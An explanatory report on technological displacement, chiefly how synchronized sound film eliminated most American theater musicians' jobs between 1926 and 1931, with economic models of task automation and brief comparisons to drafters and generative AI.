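# How recording displaced theater musicians and computer-aided design displaced drafters, and what both cases suggest about generative AI

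## What displacement is and how machines change the skill a job requires

Technological displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or program does the work instead. Two American occupations went through it at very different speeds. Theater musicians, who played live in theaters and cinemas, including for silent films, lost about half their jobs between 1926 and 1931 as films gained recorded sound. Drafters, who turn engineers' and architects' designs into technical drawings, had decades to adjust. From the 1960s, computer-aided design (CAD), software for making, changing and storing technical drawings and models, took over much of their work at the drawing board. Drafters used to enter the trade from high school or an apprenticeship, but most now need a college program. Generative AI, which produces text, images, music and code on request, now raises similar questions for many more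 workers.

The term displacement excludes jobs that disappear because of a recession, foreign competition or the closure of a business, though those losses often coincide with the arrival of a new machine. It is also hard to isolate a machine's effect on the schooling a job requires. Degrees spread through the whole American workforce in the same decades that employers were asking drafters for more schooling, even in jobs that no computer made harder. Computer-aided design may have raised the requirement by making drafting harder, but the timing alone is little evidence that it did.

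### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a set of tasks. A drafter, for example, works out how parts fit together and redraws the sheet when the engineer changes a dimension. Suppose one drawing takes an hour of fitting and three hours of redrawing. Once a machine does the redrawing, the drafter can finish four drawings in the time one used to take. All of the drafter's output then depends on skill at fitting, so that skill becomes more valuable.

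Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the transfer of tasks from people to machines the displacement effect. It reduces the share of income that goes to labor. The creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, which they call the reinstatement effect, works against it. They attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, a weaker flow of new tasks and slower productivity growth. These findings describe the national economy, and the new tasks may not go to the people who lost the old ones.

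Firms often can't split a job up and give each task to whichever person or machine does it most cheaply, because the tasks are hard to separate. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes between weak and strong bundles of tasks. AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower human job, while the tasks in a strong bundle depend on each other enough to stay together. The paper also points out that AI can redraw the boundaries between jobs without fully automating any task, because it changes the cost of passing work from one person to another.

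Machines have rarely taken over every task in a job. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Telegraph operators also disappeared, but he classes them separately because customers stopped wanting telegrams. The cinema orchestra looks more like the elevator operator than like most of Bessen's occupations, because a soundtrack replaced the entire performance.

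### How many jobs remain

When a machine only makes people faster at a task, employment can rise or fall. The result depends partly on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

Let output per worker in a task rise r-fold, let the task make up a share s of the product's cost, and let the demand elasticity be e. Each unit of the product now needs only 1/r as much of the task's labor. Only the share s gets cheaper, so the price falls from 1 to 1 − s + s/r. Buyers then take (1 − s + s/r)^(−e) times as much as before. Multiplying the quantity by the labor per unit gives the factor by which employment in the task changes:

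(1 − s + s/r)^(−e) / r

When r = 3 and e = 1, employment stays the same if the task is the product's entire cost, because the price falls to a third and buyers purchase three times as much. If the task is 5 percent of the cost, the price falls by only about 3 percent, purchases barely rise, and employment drops to about 35 percent of its former level. The table shows employment after productivity triples, as a percentage of the level before.

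| Task's share of cost | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 57.7 | 100 | 300 |
| 50 percent | 40.8 | 50 | 75 |
| 5 percent | 33.9 | 34.5 | 35.7 |

In the bottom row, the elasticity of demand would have to be about 32 to save those jobs, far above what economists normally estimate. When workers' pay is a small part of the final product's price, as with drafters on a bridge project, growing sales of the product do almost nothing to protect their jobs.

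The arithmetic depends on strong assumptions. Producers must pass the whole saving on to buyers. If they keep it as profit, the price does not change and employment falls to 1/r of its original level, which is a third in this example. The elasticity must also stay constant however far the price falls. Wages, other costs and the quality of the product must not change, and the machine must add no cost.

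Bessen's history of manufacturing shows that assuming a constant elasticity of demand can be badly wrong. He finds that when labor is the entire cost, rising productivity increases employment if the elasticity is above one and reduces it if the elasticity is below one. His rough estimates of elasticity fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He argues that early buyers had many unmet uses for cheap cloth, while later buyers had nearly all the cloth they wanted. Output per worker in cotton rose almost thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Later productivity gains reduced employment. The same kind of technological improvement can therefore add jobs for decades and then eliminate them.

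Elastic demand protects jobs less when a machine can fill a whole position. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports simulations of a labor market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although Bessen's rule would predict more jobs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by less than one point. AI did about a third of the work in either case, but firms grew enough to keep the people as well only at the higher elasticities. At the low elasticity, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs that people lost, and layoffs for 8.6. These sizes mean little outside the simulation, but the split is a useful warning that an occupation can close to newcomers while most of its existing members stay.

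### Which tasks go

The number of tasks a machine takes over is a poor guide to the skill that the remaining work requires. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compares crossing guards, whose median annual earnings are $36,370, with air traffic controllers, whose median is $137,380. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but almost any adult can learn to guard a crossing, while few can direct aircraft.

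Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) gives the full theory. It ranks tasks by the expertise they require and assumes that a worker can do every task up to a certain level and none above it. It also assumes that an occupation's tasks can't be split among workers, so everyone in it must do all the tasks that machines do not. Only people who can do the hardest remaining task can therefore enter the occupation. In this theory, machines take over the easiest tasks first. While they do only an occupation's easier tasks, its workers produce more and their pay rises. Once machines take over the hardest task, anyone can do what is left, so newcomers arrive and pay falls to the level of unskilled work. The same occupation can go through both stages.

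The main example is two clerical jobs that computers changed heavily. Computers took over the routine bookkeeping that accounting clerks did and left them the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks still counted and stocked goods, but computers took over the checks and calculations that had been the skilled part of their work. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million over the same period, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

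Autor and Thompson tested this idea by comparing government task lists for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task by how rare and specialized the words in its description were, assuming that official writers use a word like "conduit" only when they need it. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18 percent higher pay. With the number of tasks held constant, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations was associated with about 5 percent lower employment over a decade. A 10 percent increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 14 percent higher employment and 3 percent higher pay.

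These correlations could have many causes, so they also looked at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and were the first that computers took over. They calculated how the expertise each occupation required would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. As predicted, pay fell where the routine tasks had been the skilled ones and rose where they had been the easy ones. The employment result was weaker, and became statistically significant only when they dropped four occupations whose numbers had collapsed, among them telephone operators and textile machine operators. The theory assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. These four came close to breaking that assumption, and the theory is a poor guide to cinema orchestras for the same reason.

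The evidence also calls for caution because changes in expertise alone account for less than 4 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations, and even less of the variation in employment growth. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for their output ran out, which is Bessen's mechanism, rather than because qualified people were scarce. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

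The assumption that a job can't be divided among workers also fits poorly with how people enter a trade. An apprentice does the easy tasks but cannot yet do the hard ones, and the model doesn't include such workers. In a real drawing office, a machine that takes over the easy tasks may remove the beginner's job and leave the expert's requirements unchanged. Fewer people can enter the trade in both accounts, but the apprentice's problem is that nobody will now pay for the years of learning.

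### Why employers ask for degrees

Deskilling is a fall in the skill a job requires after its tasks change, and upskilling is a rise. Credential inflation is a rise in the credentials employers ask for without a matching rise in the skill the job requires. Employers can tighten entry requirements in any of these cases, because they have at least three reasons to want a degree.

If the tasks have become harder, the course teaches something workers use on the job, pay should rise relative to other occupations, and people hired without the training should struggle.

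Employers may ask for degrees more often because more applicants have them. Requiring a degree rules out nine in ten applicants when one in ten has one, but only half when half do. Employers can therefore raise the requirement even if the work hasn't changed, and they are likely to relax it when workers are scarce.

The employer may instead use the degree for screening, as an easily checked sign of diligence or ability to learn, which are hard to judge in an interview. What the course taught then matters little, and a degree in an unrelated subject is often enough. Screening by degree should be weakest where the employer has a better test, such as an audition for musicians or an apprenticeship, which was partly a trial lasting several years.

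These three explanations can all apply at once, and a job advertisement rarely shows which ones do. Autor and Thompson's figures show that harder tasks can't be the whole explanation. The share of American workers with at least a four-year degree rose by about 4 percentage points per decade from 1980 to 2018, starting from 20 percent. In cleaning and protective services, and in farming and mining, the share of graduates rose by more than one point per decade even though measured expertise fell. The figures don't show whether employers had asked for the degrees or graduates had taken what jobs they could get, because they cover only who held the jobs.

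### Why occupational counts mislead

Most of the evidence on displacement consists of counts of people or jobs under an occupational title, and these counts depend heavily on the data source. In a review of 27 occupations that writers on automation often cite, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics lists about 888,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners in 2009, based on a survey of employers. Another Bureau series, which includes the self-employed, lists about 1.5 million in 2008. In an occupation with as many freelancers as music, a similar gap between sources could be larger than a machine's effect on employment.

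Job titles also change. The Bureau substantially revised its classification from 2010 and again from 2019. Matching individual titles becomes unworkable over longer periods, so Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* uses broad occupational groups for its comparison with 1880, when the census listed canalmen and hucksters but no software engineers. A job can also keep its title while the work changes completely.

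Sources also differ in how they count people with several jobs. An employer survey counts a violinist with two theater posts twice, while a census that records one occupation per person counts the same violinist once, or not at all if teaching pays more.

Even an accurate count of an occupation's workers should be compared with the overall trend. Total employment in the occupations that the Bureau could follow grew by 17 percent between 1999 and 2018, so an occupation whose employment stayed flat shrank as a share of the total. Only 21 of 669 occupations shrank at a rate of half or more per decade. Theater musicians lost as large a share of their jobs in about five years, but the Depression began in 1929, while theaters were converting to sound. Losses measured in 1933 therefore include both musicians replaced by soundtracks and musicians whose theaters had closed.

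## How sound film removed musicians from theaters, 1926 to 1931

### Who played for silent films

Silent films usually had live music, and in most theaters a single player provided it. *Going to the Movies*, a history of American cinemas from 1915 to 1928, reproduces a trade survey from 1922. Of the theaters that described their music, 46 percent had an organ, 25 percent had only a piano and 29 percent had some kind of orchestra. Almost two-thirds of these orchestras had five musicians or fewer, and less than 2 percent of the theaters had more than ten musicians.

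Many theaters changed their program several times a week, so musicians had little time to prepare. Distributors usually supplied a cue sheet, which gave the timing of each scene and suggested music for it. Abraham Lass, a pianist at a Brooklyn theater from 1923 to 1926, rarely saw one. He first saw each film along with the audience and chose the music as he played.

Music also drew audiences. When a theater in Fresno, California, asked its patrons in 1924 what attracted them, 28 percent named the music and 10 percent named the films. An owner who wanted to spend less on musicians therefore needed another source of music.

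Cinemas had created most of these jobs within a generation. International Musician (1931), the journal of the American Federation of Musicians, reported that about one-third of the union's professional members worked in theaters until early 1928. Before the film industry grew, barely 10 percent did.

In the larger cities, musicians worked in theaters on union terms. Before they organized, contractors had controlled the engagements and undercut one another, which left little for the players, according to International Musician (1930). The union's city branches, called locals, later bargained with theater owners over wages and often over the size of the orchestra. In August 1927, for example, the St. Louis local agreed to let theaters with 500 to 850 seats employ three players instead of four, and smaller theaters only one, Variety (1927) reported. The local refused lower pay for the summer.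 Most small-town players didn't belong to a union.

Theater musicians earned good wages for the time. In 1931 those in Washington, D.C., made $75 to $90 for a seven-day, 42-hour week, while a doorman at one of the city's largest theaters made about $22 for 54 hours. The usual rate in Des Moines and Omaha was $60. A 1928 financial plan for a typical 1,000-seat theater allowed $40 a week for an organist.

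### One recording for thousands of theaters

*Don Juan*, the first feature film with a synchronized score, came out in August 1926. Its system, Vitaphone, played music from a disc on a turntable that ran in step with the projector. The rival Movietone system photographed the sound onto the film itself. With either system, an orchestra played the score once in a studio, and every equipped theater received that performance with the film. *Labor Troubles*, a history of the industry's unions in these years, reports the musicians' union president Joseph Weber's estimate that film music employed only about 250 studio players in Hollywood in 1930. By January 1931, more than 13,000 theaters could play recorded scores.

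Growing demand for films did not bring the theater jobs back, because extra showings no longer needed musicians. Weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010), which paraphrases the historian Robin Kelley and appeared in *Allegro*, the magazine of the New York musicians' union local.

Sound attracted large theaters because it cost less than an orchestra. According to Allegro, the equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra cost close to $50,000 a year. At those prices, an owner who dismissed the whole orchestra would recover the cost of the equipment in two to four months.

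Financing and servicing added to the bill. Harrison's Reports (1928), a trade paper for theater owners, printed the terms that Western Electric, the leading supplier, offered in August 1928. The theater owner paid a quarter of the price by the time installation was complete and the rest over 104 weeks, with interest, insurance and servicing included in the weekly payment. Western Electric kept ownership of the equipment and leased it to the theater owner for ten years. The table adds up the payments for a complete set and compares them with the wages of musicians earning $60 a week.

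| Seats in theater | List price | Weekly payment | Total over two years | Players that sum would employ for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | $11,300 | $122.80 | $15,600 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 to 1,750 | $15,300 | $169.80 | $21,500 | 3.4 |
| Over 1,750 | $19,800 | $221.80 | $28,000 | 4.5 |

A large theater with fifteen players would therefore save about $72,000 in two years. A small theater with one organist at $40 a week would save $4,160 in wages and spend $15,600. Since about 70 percent of the theaters in the 1922 survey had only an organ or a piano, wage savings can't explain why so many of them installed sound at the early prices.

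Theater owners had little choice but to install sound equipment, because their audiences could go elsewhere. *Exhibition*, a history of cinemas during the change to sound, describes patrons around Battle Creek, Michigan, driving past their local theaters to hear talking pictures in the city. Albert Warner of Warner Bros. warned that theaters without the equipment might have to show sound films without the sound. In two weeks of March 1929, months before the stock market crash, 313 theaters closed. Even owners who could afford the equipment couldn't be sure of a return. In *Clayton Theater* (1930), a Harvard Business Reports case study of one such decision, the manager could not assure the directors that higher attendance would cover the added expense unless ticket prices rose.

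Prices soon fell far enough to change this calculation. Western Electric advertised a payment plan in Film Daily, another trade paper, with a modest down payment and then as little as $30 a week for three years, less than the organist's wage. RCA, its main competitor, offered equipment in the same paper for $2,500 or $2,995, plus installation, to theaters with up to 1,000 seats.

Theaters could also replace musicians with machines without showing talking pictures. Exhibitors Herald carried an advertisement for the Phototone, a phonograph with a loudspeaker, at $500, or about three months of an organist's pay. According to the advertisement, 700 theaters used it. Someone in the theater changed the records to suit the scenes of a silent film. Western Electric sold a more expensive version, and the Victor phonograph company prepared lists matching its records to new films.

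### The national count

In August 1931, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics published a national study of the change. It relied mainly on interviews with union and theater company leaders and on records they supplied. The country had 140 sound machines in operation in August 1927. The number of theaters with sound reached 1,300 by January 1929 and 13,128, out of 21,993 theaters, by January 1931.

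The figures for musicians come from a union tax of 2 percent on working members' earnings, which funded the Federation's advertising campaign against recorded music. The number of theater musicians who paid it fell from 19,780 in fiscal year 1928–29 to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 in 1930–31. The Bureau gave the total loss as 9,885 jobs, about half the 1928–29 number, although its own figures differ by 9,985. In New York City, the number of musicians employed in theaters fell 53 percent, from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

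The tax records probably understate the full loss. Theaters had begun dismissing players before the first of these fiscal years ended, and *Labor Troubles* estimates that as many as 2,600 theater musicians were looking for work by the end of 1928. *Allegro* puts the number in cinema orchestras at around 22,000 in 1926. The drop from that figure to 9,795 is 55 percent, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same group. The tax records also leave out nonunion players, who were common in the small towns where a theater had only one pianist or organist.

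The Bureau divided theaters into three types. The largest, such as the Roxy in New York, offered a film, a concert by 50 to 75 musicians and a vaudeville show. Vaudeville was a stage program of short, unconnected acts, such as singers, acrobats and comedians, and it needed live accompaniment. The second type combined films with vaudeville and employed from 7 to about 40 musicians. The third showed only films and had employed one to seven. According to the Bureau, sound eliminated the musicians' jobs in the film-only theaters and did not change the number in the other two types.

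### What happened in Washington

Three months later, the Bureau published a closer study of Washington, D.C. It chose the city because it believed the Depression had affected Washington less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there had also completed the change to sound.

Washington had 38 cinemas for white audiences and 12 for Black audiences. The table shows the number of musicians in each type of theater, including eight relief musicians. It leaves out two white theaters that opened only twice a week.

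| Type of theater | Number of theaters | Average seats | Players before | Players after | Share cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, downtown, films and vaudeville | 3 | 2,680 | 78 | 61 | 22% |
| White, large downtown, films only | 5 | 1,475 | 58 | 8 | 86% |
| White, small downtown, films only | 5 | 296 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| White, large neighborhood, films only | 11 | 1,016 | 22 | 1 | 95% |
| White, small neighborhood, films only | 12 | 421 | 14 | 0 | 100% |
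| Black, large | 5 | 835 | 17 | 2 | 88% |
| Black, small | 7 | 302 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

White theaters cut 108 of their 178 players, or 61 percent, and Black theaters cut 21 of 23, or 91 percent. The whole gap comes from the three downtown white theaters with vaudeville, which kept most of their musicians because a soundtrack couldn't accompany live acts. The other white theaters cut 91 of 100 players, or 91 percent.

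Even Washington's vaudeville theaters lost musicians, which contradicts the Bureau's August report. The number they employed fell from 78 to 61 for the winter and 55 for the summer. The Washington figures deserve more weight here because they count positions in particular theaters, while the August report generalized about the whole country from a few well-known examples.

Washington's first sound equipment arrived in December 1927, and the last theaters converted by the middle of 1930, but the union theaters all cut musicians together in October 1930. That month the musicians' local and the theater owners' association signed a new agreement that set the number of players for each group of theaters. If the previous agreement had also set these numbers, an owner who installed sound in 1928 would have had to keep paying an orchestra that the films no longer needed, until the new agreement allowed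 all the owners to make cuts at the same time.

Contracts delayed job losses elsewhere too. In St. Louis, musicians at one theater received full pay for seven weeks without playing while it showed sound films. After a later dispute, the theater kept seven of them, who received a week's wages for playing about 90 seconds at each show. By August 1928 the Federation had renegotiated half of its 300 theater contracts, mostly at the old pay but with smaller orchestras. In May 1929 the San Francisco local sued to stop theaters from using sound equipment unless they also employed an organist or an orchestra, but the suit failed, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film.

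Musicians in Washington's Black theaters had no union, so no contract protected them. White theaters that showed only films eventually cut the same share of their musicians, so the union seems to have delayed the losses there without reducing them much.

### The projectionists' gains

The sound equipment that displaced musicians improved the position of projectionists. A projectionist now had to keep the sound disc in step with the picture, adjust the volume during the show and look after electrical equipment. Their union also had more bargaining power than the musicians' union, because a theater could show a sound film without an orchestra but not without a projectionist.

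Before the change, the white theaters in Washington employed 69 licensed projectionists and 34 assistants, who earned about $15 a week. Afterward they employed 107 licensed projectionists, because all 34 assistants had become licensed and two theaters had added four positions between them. The former assistants' minimum pay was now $40 to $85 a week, depending on the theater. Average pay for projectionists who already had licenses rose from $65 to $85 in the large downtown film-only theaters, but only from $40 to $42.75 in the small neighborhood theaters.

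These raises used up a good part of what the owners saved on music. Multiplying the Bureau's average wages by its staff counts gives a weekly projection bill of about $4,400 before sound and $6,950 after. The $2,550 increase is about a third of what the 100 permanent musicians would have cost at $75 each. The five small downtown theaters probably saved nothing on wages, because their projection bill rose by about $410 a week and the five organists they dismissed would have cost $375 at $75 each.

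The gains also depended on union membership. Washington's Black theaters still employed 15 projection helpers at about $12 a week in 1931. Only four or five of those theaters had unionized projectionists, who belonged to an auxiliary of the white local.

Union agreements had much the same effect in other cities. In most theaters with such an agreement, two licensed operators replaced one operator and a boy helper. Variety (1928) reported a settlement under which a theater in Burlington, Iowa, would employ three projectionists at a higher rate, while its organist would work fewer hours at a lower rate.

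The number of projection jobs that sound created nationally is uncertain. The five largest theater chains told the Bureau that the new projectionists outnumbered the roughly 10,000 musicians who had lost their jobs. The Bureau had no count that could confirm this, and the chains had an obvious interest in claiming it. Membership of the union that represented projectionists, stagehands and studio mechanics rose by about 7,700 between 1926 and 1931, and its president credited the entire increase to projectionists. Even that increase was smaller than the chains suggested. The new jobs were also little help to the musicians, because their union and the projectionists' union had no arrangement for moving them into projection work.

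Some of the projectionists' advantage soon disappeared. *Labor Troubles* describes how theaters used the move away from discs to justify smaller crews and lower pay when contracts began to expire in August 1930. Projectionists in New York accepted a 25 percent pay cut over two years. By April 1931 the studios were issuing prints with uniform sound levels, so projectionists had less need to adjust the volume during a show.

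### Sound film, the Depression and vaudeville

*Boom to Bust*, a history of the film industry's finances, calls the arrival of sound and Hollywood's changed fortunes after the 1929 crash "inextricably linked". Their effects on musicians are easier to separate, because many musicians lost their jobs while theaters were doing well.

In November 1928, almost a year before the stock market crash, Variety's *N. Y. Musicians and Organists Get Body Blow of All Time* reported that the Loew chain had dropped about 125 players from 20 theaters in and around New York after installing sound. The chain kept the orchestras in its main vaudeville theaters. In July 1929, the general manager of the Fox studio said cinema business was 30 percent above its 1928 level. *Exhibition* dates the cinema recession to the summer of 1930, when small independent theaters began to close. The large chains' revenue had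 held fairly steady through that spring.

The union tax figures can be split at roughly the same point. The first drop, of 5,920 players between 1928–29 and 1929–30, came before most theaters felt the Depression and made up 59 percent of the two-year loss. The second drop, of 4,065, coincided with falling attendance and theater closures. Even if sound caused none of the second drop, the first equaled 30 percent of the theater musicians who paid the tax in 1928–29.

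Washington gives stronger evidence, though choosing a prosperous city did not fully exclude the effects of the Depression. The cuts came a year after the crash, and hard times may have helped the owners get the agreement they wanted. Owners cutting costs generally would probably have reduced other staff too, but the same theaters employed slightly more projectionists than before and paid them better. Theaters that showed only films also cut nearly all their musicians. Even if the Depression caused all 17 job losses in the vaudeville theaters, the other white theaters lost 91 players. The study counted jobs only in theaters still operating. Some of Washington's smallest cinemas had shut because they couldn't afford sound equipment, so any players they had employed are missing from the table.

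The decline of vaudeville is harder to separate from the arrival of sound film than the Depression is. An industry representative counted 907 theaters offering vaudeville in 1919, a trade paper counted nearly 1,000 in 1922, and the Digital Public Library of America's *Competition from "Talking Pictures"* gives nearly 1,500 for 1925. These counts may use different definitions. By 1931 the Palace in New York was the only theater left on the top vaudeville circuit. Cinema owners had bought or converted the others, and some kept a few live acts between films.

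Touring drama had declined before sound films spread. About 1,500 theaters could take a traveling play in 1917, but fewer than 500 could in 1927. Musicians in those theaters lost work to silent films and other causes. The union's tax total covers theater musicians in general, so the losses that the Bureau attributed to sound would include any caused by a continuing decline in stage work.

Sound film contributed to vaudeville's decline, however. Hollywood studios disliked live acts because theaters spent money on them that could have gone to film rentals, and sound let the studios sell theaters filmed performances by famous entertainers instead. Paramount's Publix chain began replacing its stage acts with short films in April 1929. Once the acts were gone, a theater no longer needed an orchestra.

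Sound films also gave owners a way out of wage disputes. Harvard Business Reports' *Chain Theaters, Incorporated* (1930) describes a 3,000-seat San Francisco theater that combined sound films with vaudeville and faced new demands from its musicians. One of its options was to show only films and dismiss the orchestra. Before sound, the theater would still have needed musicians for its films if it had dropped vaudeville.

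The Depression gave owners another reason to make that change. As attendance fell, managers told the Bureau that audiences came for the film, so vaudeville was the first expense to cut. Musicians who lost their jobs this way in 1931 might have kept them in better times or lost them to filmed acts a year or two later. The union's tax records count them together with the organists whom soundtracks had replaced directly.

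## What became of the dismissed theater musicians in the 1930s

In 1931 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also tried to find the white musicians who had lost their jobs in Washington's cinemas under the October 1930 agreement. Its investigator worked with officers of the local musicians' union, found out what had happened to 93 of 101 people, and visited about 50 homes. The results describe their situation about a year after dismissal.

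### Whom the Bureau counted

The Bureau had trouble deciding whom to trace, because dismissals spread from one employer to another. Some theaters dismissed whole orchestras. Others dismissed more players than they needed to and then filled the vacancies with musicians from other theaters. Some hotel and restaurant orchestras replaced their own players with theater musicians, so a hotel violinist who had never played in a cinema could lose a job because of sound film.

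The Bureau and the union's leaders agreed to count every cinema musician left without a job after October 1930, even if another musician took over the position. If one of them later replaced a player outside the cinemas, the Bureau treated this as a personal adjustment and did not count the replaced player. The follow-up therefore understates how many musicians sound film put out of work.

All 101 were white. The Bureau published nothing about what became of the 21 musicians whom Washington's Black theaters had dismissed, perhaps because it relied on the white local to identify people and these musicians had no union. They had probably had less chance to save than the white musicians. The two organists whom the Black theaters kept earned $37.50 a week, about half of what organists earned in the larger white theaters.

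### A year after dismissal

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job, supported by a spouse or children | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Unknown | 8 |
| Total | 101 |

The 11 with full-time work in music played mainly in hotels and restaurants, so some of them had probably replaced other musicians. The part-time group taught, played on the radio or performed with the band of the Soldiers' Home. Some of the 20 who left the city already had jobs elsewhere and others left to look for work, but the Bureau did not say how many were in each group. Among the 73 known to have stayed, 41 percent still earned something from music, 29 percent worked in another field and 30 percent had no job.

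The Bureau printed 17 of its interviews, and several describe large cuts in pay. One organist had earned $62 a week. After his dismissal he became chief usher at the theater for $10 a week and made another $15 handling its advertising. He and his wife gave up their apartment and moved in with his mother-in-law. By the time of the interview he was assistant manager of another theater at $40 a week, had left the union and did not expect to return to music. Another organist, a widow with two children, had earned $42.50 a week. She took a department store job at $16 and then moved to a clothing store, where she made about $25. Both organists were then earning only about 60 percent of their old pay.

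Losing theater work was easier for musicians who had a second trade. One man had studied law while playing in a theater and started work as a lawyer a week after his dismissal. He earned much less than he had as a musician but preferred his new prospects. Another musician, aged 56, knew no other trade and was living on savings that he feared would not last the winter.

The Bureau gave the ages of only three of the 17 musicians whose cases it printed, who were 53, 56 and 57, and it may have mentioned age only where it seemed to be part of the difficulty. The cases therefore don't establish that older musicians fared worst. They also make the outcome look worse than the table does. Eight of the 17 had no job, compared with 22 of the 101 in the table, and none of the 17 had found full-time work in music or left the city.

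The Bureau found only two or three cases of dire need in all the homes it visited. But most of the musicians were dissatisfied and hoped to return to their profession, and few had fully adjusted to other work.

The study has no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of this hardship came from sound film. Even in Washington, a pianist looking for work in 1931 faced a much weaker market than in 1928. The Bureau also did not know how many theater musicians changed occupation in an ordinary year.

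### Radio and the work left in Washington

The musicians' local had 748 members in good standing living in Washington. Music was a second source of income for 305 of them, including 64 government employees and 48 clerks. The other 443 regarded music as their main source of income, but only 210 of them, or 47 percent, had permanent or temporary work as musicians. The rest taught, played occasionally or had no work. A dismissed theater musician therefore had to compete for engagements with more than 200 other professionals and with members who had a regular wage from another job.

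Radio was the only growing source of work the Bureau found in the amusement industry. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929, $8,133 in 1930 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But in four weeks of April 1931, the station paid 81 musicians a total of $5,086, or about $16 a week each. At the usual theater wage of $75 a week, that money would have paid for 17 full-time jobs, compared with the 100 permanent jobs the white theaters had cut.

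The Bureau could not find out whether the station had hired unemployed musicians or ones who already had jobs, but it found that some musicians in theaters and elsewhere held more than one job. Some of the new radio money may therefore have gone to musicians the theaters had kept.

### The Federal Music Project

The American Federation of Musicians estimated that by 1933 two-thirds of its members were unemployed. In 1935 the federal government set up the Federal Music Project within the Works Progress Administration (WPA), an agency that gave jobs to unemployed people. The project's main aim, according to SNAC's archival catalog entry *Federal Music Project (U.S.)*, was to employ professional musicians who were receiving public assistance. It also aimed to retrain them and help them become self-supporting.

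Time's *Music* cites a report by the Federal Music Project's director, the conductor Nikolai Sokoloff, that 15,639 people had moved to the project from relief jobs outside music. Some of those jobs were outdoors, and hundreds of musicians arrived with swollen, calloused fingers or stiff, chapped lips, which are serious problems for a violinist or a trumpeter. Playing for the project gave them a chance to recover their skill. In its 1938 report, which GG Archives' *The WPA Federal Music Project* reproduces, the WPA argued that keeping up this skill gave a musician the best chance of returning to private employment.

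The project had employed nearly 16,000 people at one time and still employed about 10,000 in 1938. Most of its musicians belonged to 40 symphony orchestras, about 80 smaller concert orchestras, 69 bands, 52 dance orchestras and various vocal groups. They gave more than 4,500 performances a month. *For the People*, an article from the New York musicians' union, Local 802 AFM, gives similar figures of about 15,000 musicians in 1936 and 10,000 at the beginning of World War II.

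Some theater musicians found work in a sister program, the Federal Theatre Project. The project employed 12,700 people at its peak, according to GG Archives' *The WPA Federal Theatre Project*, but this total also includes actors, stagehands, ushers and office staff.

To join the music project, musicians had to play well enough and generally had to be poor enough for the relief rolls. According to an account quoted on Old Magazine Articles, a website that reprints press articles, the New York project employed some 500 musicians in 1941 and had admitted them from the rolls "after stringent auditions". The best 95 played in the New York City Symphony Orchestra.

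These conditions probably excluded many former theater musicians. In Washington, 13 of the 22 without a job had a spouse or child supporting them, so they might not have qualified for relief. The project's instrumental groups also had little room for the cinemas' many organists and pianists, since orchestras and bands need mainly string, wind and brass players. An organist could teach instead, and the New York project had 188 teachers with 22,000 students in 1941.

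Local officials could also exclude people despite national policy. The project listed racial equality among its goals, but Local 802 AFM found only white men in surviving photographs of the project's Memphis band.

We can't tell from the project's numbers how many theater musicians it helped. Sokoloff's figure of 15,639 included singers, composers, copyists, librarians and piano tuners, and many of the players may have lost their jobs because of the Depression rather than sound film. The later fall in enrollment doesn't prove that musicians had found private jobs, since a smaller budget would also have reduced enrollment.

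Relief money also paid for some radio work in the 1930s. The New York station WNYC (2011) reports that the Federal Music Project underwrote half of its broadcast hours in 1936, and that the station aired about 135 of the project's broadcasts in an average month. Counting all radio engagements as new private demand would therefore exaggerate how far broadcasters had replaced theaters as employers of musicians.

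### Unemployed musicians in Britain

British cinemas were also changing to sound, and in July 1931 a member of Parliament asked how many musicians were unemployed and how far talking films were to blame. Margaret Bondfield, the Minister of Labour, replied that on June 22 employment exchanges in Great Britain had 4,478 wholly unemployed people registered for work as musicians (Hansard 1931). She had no information on how many had lost their jobs because of talking films, and she doubted that her ministry could supply a figure from before sound.

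The British figure covers a whole country, but it is much less informative than the Washington study. Without an earlier count, it can't show whether unemployment among musicians had risen. It also leaves out anyone who had given up music for another job and anyone who played part-time, two groups that made up 40 of the 101 in Washington. Many musicians without work may not have registered at an exchange.

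### Telephone operators who lost their jobs to dialing

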